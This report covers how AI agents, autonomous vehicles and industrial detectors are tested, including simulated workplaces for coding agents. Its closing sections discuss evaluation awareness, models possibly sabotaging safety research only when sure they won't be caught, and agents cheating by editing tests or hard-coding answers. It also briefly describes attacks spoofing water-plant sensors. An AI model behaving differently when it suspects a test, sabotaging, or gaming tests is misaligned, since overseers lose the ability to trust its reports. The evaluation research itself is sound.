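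Tests of software agents are cheap to run once they exist. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks at roughly $800 in model fees. Setting up the tests is the larger burden. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for this, a single benchmark could take someone a week to set up.

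AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives a better idea of the labour involved in testing a company's actual product. It draws on 17 case studies from a pilot in Singapore, in which outside testers examined generative AI applications for the organisations deploying them. Many of the tests took testers and deployers a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Computing and model fees do not appear to have been significant, though participants shared these figures inconsistently.

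Testers spent much of the time deciding what to test and how, so most ran only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Most participants struggled to find or generate realistic test data that also covered unusual cases and attacks. Confidentiality rules sometimes prevented testers from accessing data, system instructions or the application itself. Testers also needed a lot of time from human experts to establish the right answers, and some applications gave different responses to the same input.

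A few hundred cases are enough to find common faults, but not to show that a fault is very rare. Qi and colleagues write that, as a rule of thumb, many teams tolerate catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk scenarios. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 independent scenarios without a catastrophe, roughly ten times as many as most testers in the pilot used. A company planning such a test should budget for creating the scenarios, which costs more than running them.

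### Early field tests or mostly simulation

Some developers, most clearly Waabi, want to do most of their testing in simulation. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, who previously worked on self-driving cars at Uber, told FreightWaves' *Waabi CEO sees success in simulation* that the traditional approach kept needing more people, money and miles on the road. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company says its simulation is accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without driving large numbers of real miles. The calculations in *Driving to Safety* support part of this argument, since no developer can drive billions of miles before release. Simulation also lets testers repeat a near-collision thousands of times without risking anyone's life.

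Urtasun accepts that the argument depends on the simulator's quality, and told Tech Brew (2025) that passing every simulated test is worthless if the results do not match reality. Waabi compares its simulated truck with real trucks on real roads and reports an average realism score of 99.7%. That is more evidence than most simulator makers offer, but an average is the wrong figure for a safety claim. The two simulators in the pedestrian study also agreed most of the time but differed badly on failures. Waabi would need to show a similar match in the rare, dangerous situations for which it most wants to replace road testing. In April 2025 its trucks were still driving on public roads in Texas with human safety drivers.

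The argument for early field testing is that a simulator contains only the hazards its programmers thought of, so it could leave out something like the steam from a cleaning machine. According to a National Academies committee, the US Air Force traditionally checks a system against its technical specification first, and only later has representative users try it in realistic conditions. The committee concluded that this clear separation doesn't work for AI, because developers retrain it as operating conditions change. It wants testing throughout the system's life, but accepts that testers could check an updated model in a digital twin under realistic conditions before it returns to service.

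Early field tests expose people near the system to faults that a week of simulation would have found. They also take a long time to produce the events that matter. At the hypothetical warehouse, people step into a truck's path about twice a week, so a month-long trial would produce about eight crossings.

Much of this disagreement goes away if testers distinguish between letting a system observe and letting it act. A system in shadow operation can observe real conditions from the first day without controlling anything, and testers can use its recordings to decide what to simulate. Qi and colleagues place shadow operation late in the sequence for software agents, which makes sense because an agent may leak private data by reading it and calling an outside service. A forklift camera with no network connection and a disconnected stop signal cannot cause harm this way, so its testers can start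 in the warehouse.

### A mix for the forklift camera

The claim for the invented camera depends mainly on whether it recognises real people in this warehouse's light, and then on how quickly the brakes engage. The testers should spend most of their money on testing these two things.

They should begin with three months of shadow operation on the working trucks. The drivers carry on as before, so the only new burden is the loss of privacy for staff who appear in the video. In three weeks, one truck driving 40 hours a week provides the 120 hours needed to measure the false-stop rate. The remaining time is needed to estimate the number of crossings, because the whole injury calculation depends on it. If people step out 100 times a year, three months will yield about 25 crossings, enough to estimate that the yearly figure is between roughly 65 and 150. The video also shows what people wear,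 what they carry and where the light is poor.

Meanwhile, a detailed simulator can run about 3,000 crossings in 25 hours of computing. The simulator should use the production software from the start, because the maker already has it. These runs are for finding difficult combinations, such as a crouching person half hidden by a rack. They should not count towards the 300 crossings, because nobody has shown that the camera recognises simulated and real people equally well.

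To measure the delay, the testers need the real controller on a rig for a day or two. They should feed the recorded video directly into it, since pointing the camera at a monitor would add glare and flicker that the warehouse doesn't have. The rig can issue thousands of stop commands while the controller is busy with other work. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 0.3 metres to the truck's stopping distance, so a rare slow response could matter as much as poor detection.

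The largest share of the budget should go on staged crossings with real people in a closed hall. If 100 people cross four times each, with the same correlation of 0.1 as before, the 400 crossings count as about 308 independent ones. A run with no failures would put the upper limit just under 1%, and 100 volunteers are easier to find than 300. The same people can cross four more times in dim light to give a separate figure for the loading bay. At one crossing every four minutes, all 800 would take about seven days. At Mcity's non-member rates, a track and driver for that long would cost about $70,000, but an ordinary warehouse hall should be much cheaper, since the test doesn't need road features such as roundabouts.

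The testers should keep the difficult cases from the simulator in a separate set, because crossings chosen for their difficulty can't be used to estimate the ordinary miss rate. They also need to check that the truck stops within 1.5 metres once the brakes engage. Brakes vary much less than people do, so 20 or 30 full stops with different loads and nobody nearby should be enough.

The owner should connect the stop signal only after that, on two working trucks running at reduced speed with a supervisor for about four weeks. This trial is meant to show how the drivers behave, and it will produce too few crossings for a useful estimate of the miss rate. The estimate that one miss in ten hurts someone depends partly on drivers braking for themselves. If they start leaving the braking to the camera, that could rise to three in ten, which would triple injuries.

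Once the camera is in regular use, the owner should keep logging its stops and near misses, and the maker should add the difficult ones to a permanent set of recordings. Every new software version should be tested on those recordings before it reaches a truck. New crossings in the hall are also needed when the recognition model changes, but not for minor changes such as the colour of the dashboard light.

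## Building indoor and outdoor test facilities

The forklift camera plan spends most of its budget on 800 crossings in a closed hall, half of them in dim light. Testers must be able to create the hazard on demand in the hall and record each crossing independently of the camera. Vehicle engineers and industrial security researchers have built facilities that allow both, and the forklift testers can borrow from their designs.

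### Listing the hazards

Three months of shadow operation in the hypothetical warehouse should record about 25 crossings. The testers could sort these by what the person was doing, then divide the 400 crossings planned for normal light among those activities in the same proportions.

| What the person does | Seen on site | Staged in the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Walks upright out of an aisle | 15 | 240 |
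| Steps out from between parked pallets | 5 | 80 |
| Carries something that hides the upper body | 3 | 48 |
| Crouches or bends in the truck's path | 1 | 16 |
| Walks backwards, pulling a trolley | 1 | 16 |

If the testers keep the proportions, they can apply the overall miss rate to the warehouse, but they learn little about the rare kinds of crossing. A run of sixteen crouching crossings without a miss is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 17%. The list may also be incomplete, because a kind of crossing that makes up a tenth of the total has a 7% chance of not appearing among 25. The testers can fill some of the gaps from accident reports and conversations with drivers. Crossings added this way belong in the separate set of difficult cases.

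Crossings of the same kind can also differ greatly in difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, grade each case at the Mcity track by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. For vehicles that cut in ahead, they compared each staged case with how human drivers braked in 11,701 real examples from a public driving dataset. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than about 99% of the human responses, and infeasible if it requires harder braking than any driver in the data achieved. They left out trivial and infeasible cases and sampled high-risk ones most densely.

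The same calculation works for the forklift. If the truck is moving at 3 metres per second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, it must brake at 1.1 metres per second squared to avoid a person who appears 5 metres ahead. This rises to 2.1 at 3 metres and 4.1 at 2 metres, which is more than the brakes can deliver. No camera could prevent that last collision, so the testers should leave such cases out of the miss rate. The owner still has to count them on site because people are still hurt. A lower speed limit near aisle ends would protect them more than a better camera.

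### Staging the hazards

Mcity's testers use a dummy car and a dummy child, each on a motorised platform low enough for a real car to drive over. The platform adjusts its movement to the approaching car so the encounter begins at the planned distance and relative speed.

A soft target also has to produce realistic readings in the sensor under test. According to *Real-world Troublemaker* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the ISO 19206 standard covers targets' physical characteristics, such as size and reflective properties. But a dummy that reflects radar correctly may still lack the swinging arms and changing outline of a person walking. The forklift testers therefore need real people walking behind a barrier to measure the miss rate, and can reserve a dummy for runs that would endanger a person.

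To signal the walker to set off at the right moment, the truck can break a light beam across its route, switching on a small lamp that only the walker sees. Walkers take a varying fraction of a second to react, so testers should grade each crossing by the truck's actual distance when the walker entered its path, rather than the planned distance.

Proving grounds control the surroundings too. The Chinese news site 人民网 reported in *这座试验场，让“聪明的车”开上“智慧的路”* (2026) that a 43-hectare proving ground in Shenzhen has street lights with adjustable brightness, grass and gravel verges, and lane markings that staff can change to other countries' formats. In its emergency-braking test, the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator so that all the braking comes from the system. Motorpage's *В Китае запустили уникальную лабораторию для экстремальных тестов автопилотов* describes a Chinese laboratory of more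 than 5,000 square metres that reproduces rain, thick fog and different light levels, with cars travelling at up to 130 km/h.

Singh and colleagues argue that a weather setting, such as artificial rain, provides evidence only after a defined test measures how the sensor and the controls respond to it. For the forklift, a wet floor affects both. If it reduces the truck's deceleration to 2 m/s², the truck needs 3.15 metres to stop instead of 2.4. Puddles may also reflect lamps into the camera. The testers should try the wet floor and dim light separately first, then together, because the loading bay is the darkest part of the warehouse and rain blows in there.

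### Recording what happened

At Mcity, the dummies and the tested car carry satellite receivers accurate enough to provide the ground truth. Liu and colleagues attached no other device to the car for this purpose. Their equipment sent the car no data, so the car had to find the dummy with its own sensors.

Satellite positioning works badly under a warehouse roof, so the forklift testers need another way to track positions, such as ceiling cameras that follow reflective markers. The markers should go on top of the walkers' helmets, where the ceiling cameras can see them but the truck's camera cannot. A bright marker on the chest would make every walker easier for the truck to recognise.

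Some sites measure positions from the roadside instead. At the carmaker Changan's unmanned proving ground in Chongqing, roadside computers and cameras recognise objects, supply their true positions and calibrate equipment automatically, according to IT之家's *效率提升 300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (2026). This is convenient, but a roadside recognition model could miss the same person in a dark coat that the system under test misses. The record would then show an empty road, and the failure would not be counted. Wherever possible, the ground truth should come from a different kind of measurement than the one the system under test uses.

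The instruments also need a common clock. If the camera recognises someone at 2.6 metres and needs to do so by 2.4, a timing error of 0.07 seconds is enough to turn a pass into a failure, or the reverse. A flash that every camera can see, with a simultaneous electrical pulse recorded in the controller's log, shows how far apart the clocks are. Repeating it at the end of the run shows whether they drifted. Security researchers have had similar problems with their data. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of recorded network attacks, found wrong timestamps, attack times that disagreed with the documentation, and unexplained gaps in the recordings. Such problems often go unreported.

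Calibration records matter for the same reason. Singh and colleagues give the example of a robot's contact-force recording, which may be complete but still can't support a safety claim because the calibration file is missing. The forklift testers should file the camera's height, angle and lens settings with each day's runs.

Finally, testers have to repeat their runs. In simulation, Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and failed the car if it crashed in any of them. This catches consistent faults better than occasional ones. If a case causes a crash on one run in five, three runs have only a 49% chance of revealing it. In the hall, a few people could make the same crossing ten times to show how much the recognition distance varies when almost nothing else changes. These repeats would add little evidence on the miss rate because they come from the same people.

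Automation can shorten the wait between runs. Lu and Wang (2026) report in *Traffic Safety Test System Gets Smart* that a system developed at Chang'an University takes three days to run dangerous scenarios that used to take half a year, and Changan claims a 300% gain in efficiency at its own site. Neither figure measures whether the faster tests find the same faults.

### Targets that react

On most proving grounds, the targets follow a fixed script. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure at Tongji University in Shanghai, in which the tested car turns left across the path of an oncoming target vehicle. Once the two are about 5 seconds from a collision, the target drives straight on at 3 metres per second, whatever the car does. The car brakes and the target passes. Because the script never changes, a developer can tune the car to it, and the car can pass with one standard reaction.

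The Tongji researchers replaced the scripted target with one that responds to the tested car. The target reports its position 20 times a second over a 5G network, and a central computer predicts how the tested car will react to each move the target could make. The computer then chooses a move that creates the intended level of danger, with smaller penalties for jerky driving and for leaving the planned route. If both vehicles keep waiting for each other, the computer ends the interaction after ten seconds.

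The researchers measured danger by the time gap between the two vehicles reaching the point where their paths cross. They made at least 30 valid runs with each method. The smallest gap differed from the planned one by an average of 2.1 seconds with the script and 0.73 seconds with the reactive target. The reactive target also produced more varied encounters, with its speed varying about ten times as much from run to run as the scripted target's. An error of 0.73 seconds is still large, given that the researchers count any gap under 2.3 seconds as a severe conflict.

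That experiment used one target, at jogging pace, in one kind of turn, and did not include weather. *Tongji University Unveils World's First Cloud-Controlled Autonomous Driving Test System* (City News Service) describes a far larger system that Tongji presented in November 2026. The system controls dozens of traffic participants that interact with the tested car in six scenarios. In one, pedestrians or animals suddenly appear in fog, and in another, vehicles merge while the car is on a roundabout. Tongji had already launched a cloud-controlled system with multiple participants in July 2024, which was also called a world first in *Tongji University launches world's first unmanned cloud-controlled autonomous vehicle testing system* (Gabriella, 2024). Both announcements rely on the university's own account and include no test results, so the left-turn experiment is better evidence for the method.

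Reactive targets make cars harder to compare, because a cautious car and a bold one provoke different behaviour and so face different tests. A sensible facility would keep a set of scripted targets for comparing cars and use the reactive ones to look for faults. In the forklift hall, the equivalent of a reactive target is a walker who steps out, steps back when the truck slows, and changes direction again as it sets off.

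Mcity creates dense traffic in another way, by surrounding one real car with virtual vehicles, much as Waabi does with its trucks. A simulator synchronizes the virtual traffic with the car and the track's traffic signals, and the virtual vehicles respond to the car's movements. Liu and colleagues tested a Lincoln sedan in this traffic, with the open-source software Autoware driving. On one lap a virtual vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still "hit" it. The Lincoln had the right of way, but the researchers concluded that it could have avoided the collision by acting earlier.

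Mcity did this without a fleet of robots, but the researchers bypassed the Lincoln's perception software and gave it the exact positions of the other vehicles. The laps therefore tested the car's decisions and physical response, but not whether it could detect another car. The platform can also insert virtual vehicles into the camera images, which would test more of the system. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes an earlier Mcity experiment with virtual traffic and a real Audi. It notes that preparing the car could require a lot of help from the facility, and that the set-up would not move easily to another track.

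For tests that did include perception, Liu and colleagues used the dummies again. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software faced an oncoming car turning left in five cases and a child crossing away from a crosswalk in five others. It passed all ten at about 20 miles per hour. Even if the cases had been a random sample of such encounters, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The researchers say the result shows that an outside tester can examine a commercial car without the maker's cooperation, and it is good evidence of that.

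### A low-cost outdoor test

Some outdoor tests need only a car, cones and an attentive supervisor. In Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench* (September 2026), four language models took turns controlling the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla. They issued one command at a time on a fixed course of cones, while a human stood ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat. The table shows how much of the course's centreline the car covered while staying within 4 metres of it.

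| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

On the successful attempt, the car travelled 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, an average of about 1.5 km/h. Model fees for all 11 attempts came to roughly $15 at list prices, excluding the cost of the car, the site and the people.

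The result shows only that GPT-6 Astra, using this control software and with a supervisor present, steered a real car round this course once in two attempts. One success in two is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The second attempt followed the first in the same chat, so the model could use what it had learned about these cones, and a single improvement is not enough to distinguish that learning from luck. The test scores only progress round the cones, so it provides no evidence of how the model would respond to a pedestrian or another car.

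The design is still good for a first look at what models can do with a real car. Ramabadran and colleagues publish a trace and a video of each run, so outsiders can check the scores. They could turn it into a test of driving skill by moving the cones between attempts, starting a new chat each time and running each model at least 20 or 30 times.

### A water plant that researchers can attack

Industrial security researchers are short of data because plant owners, worried about safety and their customers' privacy, seldom share it (Lin, 2020). The research centre iTrust at the Singapore University of Technology and Design therefore built small working plants of its own. The first, SWaT, opened in March 2015 with funding from Singapore's defence ministry and advice from the national water agency, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. It treats water in six stages and produces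 5 gallons (about 19 litres) a minute, according to Goh, Adepu and colleagues' *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*.

A detector for such a plant learns the pattern of normal readings and raises an alarm when readings differ from that pattern. To produce test data for detectors, iTrust ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it over the next four, recording 51 sensors, pumps and valves once a second. *DAICS* (2020) describes an attack that falsely lowered a water-level sensor's readings by half a millimetre a second for seven minutes, a total of 21 centimetres, to trick the controller into overfilling the tank. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes another, in which the attackers froze a sensor's reading at 700 millimetres and kept the pump that empties the tank running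 for 20 minutes.

Unlike a real plant, SWaT gives researchers a known start time for each attack and lets the attackers push the water to dangerous levels without affecting anyone's supply. iTrust shares the recordings with researchers for free. *DKD-KAN* (2026) still calls the 2015 recording the most commonly studied version. Its wide use has exposed several weaknesses.

Researchers disagree on the number of attacks. iTrust counts 41 and most papers count 36, while *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) counts 35 because it merges two that ran back to back. The same paper found one attack whose start and end times matched nothing on the official list, and two events whose labels were inconsistent about which component was attacked. It also points out that an attack's effects can appear minutes late and continue after the attack ends. A detector's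 correct report of a disturbed tank during that time may therefore be counted as a false alarm.

The labels are worse for network traffic. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) had to estimate which packets belonged to attacks in a later SWaT recording, because the recording had no packet labels. Scores based on such estimates partly measure how well the detector agrees with a guess. Since July 2022, iTrust has supplied the data "as is" and no longer answers questions about it.

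One attack can also distort the scores because it lasted 598 minutes, while every other attack took less than 30. At one record a second, it accounts for about 35,900 of the 54,621 attack records that *DKD-KAN* counts, or 66%. A detector that caught only this attack would find two-thirds of the attack records but only one of the 35 attacks. Plant operators care about attacks rather than individual records, so papers should report how many attacks a detector caught and how quickly.

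Many of the attacks were also fairly simple. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) classifies 26 of the 36 as affecting a single point in a single stage, and the attackers usually did not hide the resulting changes from the plant's other sensors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that when outside teams attacked the live plant, one detector worked well on attacks that visibly disturbed the process but failed on replay attacks, which show the operator a false picture of the plant's state. iTrust's *Datasets* includes recordings from later exercises of this kind, which make a useful second test because the attackers did not build the plant.

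The broader problem is that results from SWaT may not apply to other plants. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and found that they used an average of 1.3 datasets each. It adds that the most widely used datasets usually cover only certain industries and a small share of conceivable attacks. According to *IPAL* (2021), results may not carry over because attackers often design an industrial attack for one or a few targets. Plants also differ in size. The hackfest paper counted 42 sensors and actuators at SWaT and suggested that a commercial plant may have hundreds or more. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists realism and dependence on particular datasets among the field's persistent challenges.

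A good SWaT score is therefore evidence that a detector found certain attacks on this plant. Before relying on the detector, a water company would have to record normal operation at its own plant, count the false alarms, and stage attacks on a replica or an isolated part of the plant.

### Shared facilities in the European Union

Most small companies cannot afford a proving ground or a water plant. The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, launched in 2023, give them access to existing sites and specialist staff. The facilities form four networks, for manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. The EU and its member states share the cost of more than €220 million over five years. The forklift camera's maker would probably use the manufacturing network, AI-MATTERS.

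These facilities differ from the regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, in which public authorities supervise the development and testing of AI systems. A sandbox can produce guidance and a documented process, but Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation for technical validation. A visit to a shared test site should not be taken as validation either, so a buyer should ask the camera maker which crossings the site staged, how it measured the ground truth and what the camera missed.

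### Faults that recur

Walkers who know that a truck is coming tend to be easier for the camera to detect, because they look towards the truck, walk at an even pace and avoid stepping out late. Compared with people in the site video, walkers in the hall vary less in speed and face the camera more often. Testers can make the walkers less predictable by giving them a picking task and varying the delay before the signal. Some runs should have no crossing, so that the driver cannot assume that one is coming.

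If the maker tunes the camera on footage from the hall, the software may learn to use features of the hall to recognize people. For example, it may associate the steel barrier with people, because the barrier stands in front of every walker in the hall but appears in no warehouse aisle. Testers could detect this because the camera would stop for the barrier when nobody is behind it, and its recognition distance would fall when they repaint the barrier or hang a different backdrop. The maker should never train on footage from the hall used for the final test.

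Having too many easy hazards is harder to notice because the results look good. If the camera recognises nearly every walker with 5 metres to spare, the testers have probably staged too few crossings in which people step out from behind pallets. They can check by comparing the braking required for each staged crossing with the braking required for crossings on site. They should also report misses separately for each level of difficulty.

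The last fault comes from how the sensor is mounted. A test engineer may bolt the camera to a clean bracket 2 metres up, while the product's camera sits 1 metre up on a mast that shakes and sometimes has a load in front of it. If the lower edge of the picture points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the higher camera's view of the floor starts about 3.5 metres away, and the lower one's starts at 1.7 metres. The two cameras then capture different parts of a person at the distance where the truck must brake. In the hall recordings, nearby people and the floor also appear lower in the picture, there is less blur, and the same person becomes recognisable at a different distance. Testers can catch most of these differences before the first run by parking the test truck and a working truck in the same spot and comparing their pictures.

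## Building simulated workplaces for AI agents

A simulated workplace for a coding agent needs files to work on, an account that limits what the agent can open, tools to act with and a user who gives it work. These are the software equivalent of the forklift hall's floor, truck and people who step in front of the truck.

### Files, accounts and planted hazards

Suppose a company wants evidence that its monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to delete files outside the project. The testers copy the company's folder structure, fill it with made-up payroll records and backups, and give the agent an account with the same permissions as the real one. If the real account cannot open the payroll folder, the test account should not be able to either, because a deletion that permissions would normally prevent is not evidence about the monitor.

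The hazard should arise from ordinary work. For example, the user asks the agent to free disk space, and the project contains an old clean-up script with a setting that points to the shared backups instead of the temporary files. An agent that runs the script without reading it deletes the backups. If the user ordered the agent to delete the payroll records, the test would instead measure whether the agent refuses a bad order.

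A careful agent may read the script and correct the setting, which leaves the monitor nothing to block. To get 300 attempts, the testers can either instruct the agent to make the deletions or insert the commands into recorded sessions themselves. Each dangerous session also needs a harmless version with the same folders, request and script, but the correct setting. Otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by blocking every session that contains an old clean-up script. The testers should also vary the workplaces, because 30 deletions in each of ten copied folders would test the monitor on only ten sets of files.

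To establish the ground truth, the testers save a copy of the files before and after each session, and the operating system records every command in a log the agent cannot edit. A blocked command leaves no trace in the files, so the testers should rerun it in a second copy of the workplace without the monitor. If the files outside the project survive the rerun, the monitor raised a false alarm.

Scoring by the final state of the files also suits open-ended agents, which may reach the right result by a route that the testers did not foresee. Singapore AISI recommends it for such agents, and also advises checking whether an agent did what it claims to have done. AppWorld, a set of simulated apps described in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), scores agents on the resulting state. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points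 out that a fixed rule about the final state can disagree with human judgement by rejecting a valid alternative solution. For example, if the agent moves old backups to an archive and tells the user, a rule that counts missing files would record a deletion. Someone should therefore read a sample of the sessions, including some that passed.

Testers can build on shared frameworks instead of starting from scratch. *READY or Not* (2026) describes two: Inspect, which handles tools, isolation, scoring and logs, and Harbor, which packages each task in a container (a self-contained software environment) with a script that checks the result.

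### Simulated users

Another language model usually plays the user, because hiring people for thousands of sessions is slow and expensive. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an experiment on retail customer-service tasks that compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones.

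*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users also ask more questions and are more polite than real ones, and that they are particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For the deletion test, the main worry is that a simulated user is always available to give a considered answer within seconds when the agent asks "Should I delete these too?" A real user may write "clean this up" and go to lunch, so some sessions should leave the agent's questions unanswered.

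### Where the tools' responses come from

A simulated workplace is most dependable when its tools really run. In a container with a working file system, a deleted file stays deleted without any effort from the testers. Outside services such as email and calendars are harder to include because the agent must not reach the live versions, but programmers can write replicas. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked its replicas against 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, an office software suite. Half of the interactions had succeeded and half had failed. For each one, the developers recreated the exact situation beforehand, ran the replica and compared its response with the real one. The replicas reproduced the service's specific error codes, while a simpler simulation gave generic error messages. The check is sensible, although 50 recordings amount to fewer than four per tool.

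Replicas take time to write, and an agent that tries something the programmers left out gets an error. A language model can instead invent a plausible response to any command. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately seven models do this. They gave each model the full state of a simulated system, a command and the code that the command would run, then asked for the response and the resulting changes to the system. They compared the answers with the results of running the code.

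When the command changed nothing, the models got the resulting state right in at least 97% of cases. Their accuracy was far lower when the command changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six and 4% with seven or more. The comparison was strict and the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so accuracy might be considerably higher with a better set-up. DeepSeek gave the correct response in 80% of the cases with one or two changes, so it often responded correctly while getting the state wrong. In a deletion test, a simulator with this fault could confirm that a file is gone and then include it in the next folder listing. The testers would then have no reliable record of the computer's state, and the agent would have a strong clue that the computer is fake.

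Copying real material can make a simulated workplace more realistic. Real codebases contain half-finished functions and inconsistent names, which a model asked to write "a realistic project" tends to leave out. Real system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its agent) contain details that nobody would think to invent. The copies need cleaning because they may contain passwords or customers' data, and a copied codebase still needs something to run its commands.

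The files and commands in the company's test should be real because the score depends on them. A model can play the colleague who sends an irrelevant message about lunch.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that the fidelity of the test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four benchmarks cover different risks, but a model's good rank on one is poor evidence that it will rank well on another.

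### When the agent recognises the test

Unlike a forklift camera, an AI agent may work out from the material testers give it that it is in a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It threatens the validity of a safety test because the agent may then behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in both directions: a model may behave well because it believes that someone is checking, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation harm nobody.

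Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured this ability by asking models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. They summarised the answers with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

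Suppose a model scores how likely each transcript is to be a test, giving two test transcripts 1.0 and 0.6 and two real ones 0.8 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one test and one real transcript, only 0.6 and 0.8 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it stays the same if the word "evaluation" in the question raises every score by the same amount.

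The best model in that study reached 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Li and colleagues report that the top figure on transcripts of agents at work was 0.95. Their own newer benchmark tests twelve models on 746 transcripts, with AUCs ranging from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The benchmark does not include later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which may do better still.

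The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the increase from 0.83 to 0.89 does not measure progress. Even within one study, the method can affect the score as much as the model does. A fixed set of questions understated some models' AUC by up to 0.08. All the models rated real transcripts as more realistic when Claude had written the assistant's part, so the mix of assistants in the real transcripts could change which model scored highest.

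A high AUC shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it considers the possibility unprompted while it works, or that it would behave differently if it judged a test likely.

### Unrealistic settings and unrealistic tasks

An agent can suspect it is being tested because the workplace looks fake or because the task is strange. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way the UK AI Security Institute found to separate these causes. The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and writes the tools' responses while a target model does the work. The auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, so the researchers intercepted the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and copied its tools and the way it manages long sessions.

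The researchers then took tasks from their own staff's real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor recreate them. The real and simulated sessions had the same tasks, so models could only tell them apart by the setting. When shown a pair of transcripts, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. The setting was therefore convincing to the models of the time.

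However, when the task gave the target an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research, all the models tested could distinguish the transcripts from the staff's ordinary sessions, and they often mentioned the high stakes as the reason. Better tools could not fix this, because few real users give an agent such work.

Souly and colleagues reasonably argue that an agent's behaviour in tests like these may still be representative if the agent would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use. But this holds only if suspicion arises at similar rates in both places, which nobody can check for a task that has not yet occurred in real use. They found no confirmed sabotage, and they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

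### How often a simulation passes for real

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, turned the paired comparison into a standard measure, the realism win rate. A judge model compares a test transcript with each transcript in a set of real ones, ranking the two by how likely each is to come from a real user. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic. If a test transcript ranks above 5 of 25 real ones, its win rate is 20%. A judge that cannot tell test transcripts from real ones should produce a rate of about 50%.

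They applied it to five Petri scenarios about cheating on software tests. In each, the user asks the agent to fix a bug and leave the tests alone, but one test requires a result that no correct code could produce. An agent cheats if it changes the test or writes code that merely returns the expected answer. The researchers ran each scenario ten times, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge.

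The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The judge's written reasoning suggests why, since it described the test transcript as "too clean" much less often when the auditor had the library. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of.

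The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about earlier, less realistic tests. But the experiment was too small to be conclusive, because with 50 runs per version and cheating in about half of them, chance alone could account for a difference of almost 20 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure where it is, and a win rate of 32.8% may not be high enough to produce that certainty.

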